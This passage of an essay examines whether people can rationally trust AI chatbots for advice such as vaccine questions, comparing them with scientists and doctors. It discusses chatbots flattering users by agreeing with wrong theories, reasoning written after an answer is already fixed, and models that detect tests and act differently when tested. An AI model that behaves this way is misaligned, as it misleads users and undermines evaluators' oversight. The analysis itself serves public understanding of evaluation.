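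Ortmann's answer seems the most useful for deciding whether people *should* rely on AI. It moves the question of honesty from the software to the people who test it and the companies that make it, all of whom can lie. The findings about integrity then apply, but to organisations that the public regards much less favourably than it regards scientists. His answer also covers only the uses that somebody has tested.

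### An adviser that adapts to each person

Most people judge scientists from a distance, as a group that says the same thing to everyone. Supporters of different parties disagree about whether that group is on their side. A chatbot can adapt to each user, so it could seem to be on everyone's side. If so, the political divide in trust in scientists would be a poor guide to who trusts AI.

Adaptation also changes what agreement is worth. Suppose a parent has a theory about the booster that is as likely to be right as wrong. A chatbot that agrees with 90% of right theories and 10% of wrong ones raises the parent's confidence to 90% when it agrees. If a habit of flattery makes it agree with 60% of wrong theories as well, its agreement should raise the parent's confidence only to

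0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%

The parent probably can't tell which kind of chatbot this is. Marchal and colleagues expect personalisation to increase as systems remember more about their users. They warn of systems that confirm people's biases or leave out information classed as too complex or distressing for a particular person. Anyone can read the agency's leaflet and complain about a mistake in it, but usually only the parent sees the chatbot's answer, so other people rarely get the chance to criticise it.

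The best reply is that the comparison uses the wrong experts. Family doctors also talk to people one at a time and adjust what they say, and Americans' confidence in their own healthcare providers stayed high while the federal health agencies lost trust. A good doctor adapts the explanation without changing the diagnosis, and a chatbot could do the same. Conversation also has benefits. Marchal and colleagues suggest that an AI system could explain a specialist's jargon, look for conflicts of interest and propose questions to ask, which would make the parent less dependent on the specialist.

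Flattery is also easier to study in a chatbot than in a doctor, because researchers can send a chatbot the same medical question thousands of times, vary only the opinion that the invented patient expresses, and see whether the advice changes.

### Humility by design

People trust scientists less when they seem arrogant, and sometimes trust them more when they seem humble. This is reasonable if humble scientists are more careful, or if bluffing is hard to keep up in front of colleagues who know the subject. But a company can train a chatbot to sound humble because users like it. If every chatbot sounds humble, however often it is wrong, a humble tone doesn't help people tell which ones are reliable.

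Other cues have the same weakness. Goldman's novice could judge an expert by how well they argued, but a language model can argue fluently for almost anything. Marchal and colleagues note that the reasoning a model writes out can be a plausible explanation for an answer it had already reached. Magnus's *On trusting chatbots* surveys how people decide whether to believe more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new problem. Lange adds that AI systems lack the hesitation and self-doubt that often show that a human expert is struggling. Chatbots can now write "I'm not sure", but this helps only if they write it more often when the answer is wrong.

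It doesn't matter whether a chatbot feels doubt, because researchers can compare its expressions of doubt with its mistakes on thousands of questions. Marchal and colleagues take the same view of honesty and humility in general, arguing that a system that reliably behaves honestly does the job of an honest adviser, whatever is going on inside it. They admit that current systems show these virtues only in a limited and brittle way.

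Scientists also learn to manage impressions. A university press office can coach a researcher to sound modest on television, and the humble scientists in the experiments were fictional characters whose modesty gave no information about their work. But a coached scientist's colleagues may know how that scientist normally behaves, while somebody has to test a chatbot to find that out.

### A record that belongs to an older model

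Lange describes an argument that extends Goldman's point about track records. If a source is reliably right more often than you, you will do best by adopting its judgement completely, because mixing in your own opinion can only make the result less accurate on average. The argument only works if the source stays the same. An immunologist with a good record will probably still be good a year later, but a chatbot may be running on a different model under the same name by next month.

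Even a perfect record proves less than it seems to. If the parent has checked 50 of a chatbot's answers and found no mistakes, a system that is wrong 6% of the time could still have managed this by luck about one time in 20:

0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 4.5%

After an update, the parent would have to start counting again. Haritz and colleagues argue that people's trust can follow a system's reliability only if they have a reasonably accurate understanding of what it can do and where it is likely to fail. That understanding goes out of date, and so do psychologists' experiments on how people react to chatbots. By contrast, public confidence in American science has changed slowly enough for the same survey question to be useful for half a century.

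A new model can build a track record much faster than a scientist can. Its maker can test it on 3,000 questions in a day, and if it gets them all right, its error rate on questions of that kind is probably no higher than about 0.1%. New models also tend to be better than the ones they replace. But an update that improves a chatbot on average can still make it worse on childhood vaccines, and a parent who asks it about them will have heard only about the average improvement.

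Lange rejects the idea of adopting an AI system's judgement completely. He thinks people should usually defer to a system with a well-established advantage, but should hold back or think again in four situations:

- the question lies outside the field in which the system has proved itself;
- there is evidence of bias or repeated mistakes;
- an equally reliable human or AI authority disagrees;
- the user knows something relevant that the system probably did not take into account.

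The parent can sometimes apply the last test, for example by remembering an allergy that nobody mentioned to the chatbot. The others mostly require knowledge that the parent would have to get from someone else.

### Who could check instead?

Computer-checked proofs come closest to removing the need for trust. A fairly small program confirms that every step of a mathematical proof, written in a formal language, follows from the rules. It doesn't matter who or what found the proof, how confident the source sounded or whether other models make the same mistakes. People still have to trust the checking program and make sure that the formal statement means what they think it does. For example, a program that calculates drug doses could be proven never to exceed a certain limit, but the limit could still be wrong for children. Most medical questions, such as whether a booster is worth having, can't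 be put in this form at all.

Outside evaluators are the nearest thing AI has to scientific critics, because they can examine evidence that the public can't judge and publish their criticisms. They include METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models.

Such checking is still underdeveloped. In science, many competing laboratories criticise one another's work, but few organisations can examine the most advanced AI models in depth, and they depend on the company for access to much of the evidence. Findings about one model also go out of date when the next replaces it. And evaluations of severe risks, such as help with building weapons, don't measure whether a chatbot gives parents good advice on vaccines.

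Researchers can also test models on a single subject, as *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* did in 2026. A lawyer could learn from it that even the best model was wrong on nearly one question in ten. When models failed, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so a lawyer comparing chatbots could easily mistake their agreement for confirmation. But the results don't cover medicine or models released since.

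A further problem with testing is that some AI models, unlike laboratory instruments, can detect signs that they are being tested. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, good results are weaker evidence of how it will behave with ordinary users. Restaurant inspectors arrive unannounced because restaurants clean up for inspections, but it is harder to surprise a model that can recognise a test from the questions.

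Audits can go beyond a model's answers and check how the company works, including whether it recorded failures and kept the safeguards it promised. But the auditor may not be independent of the company. Industry funding is associated with favourable results in drug trials, and an AI auditor would face a similar temptation if the company paid for the audit or had to give permission for the next one.

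**Liability** exposes a company to penalties that can't be imposed on its model. It fits the view that makers and users are responsible for what AI does, and in the disclosure experiments, advisers with a conflict of interest gave less biased advice when people could punish them. But liability works only when somebody can trace the harm to the AI. A parent whose child fell ill after a chatbot advised against the booster would have to show what the chatbot had written and that the vaccine would probably have prevented the illness.
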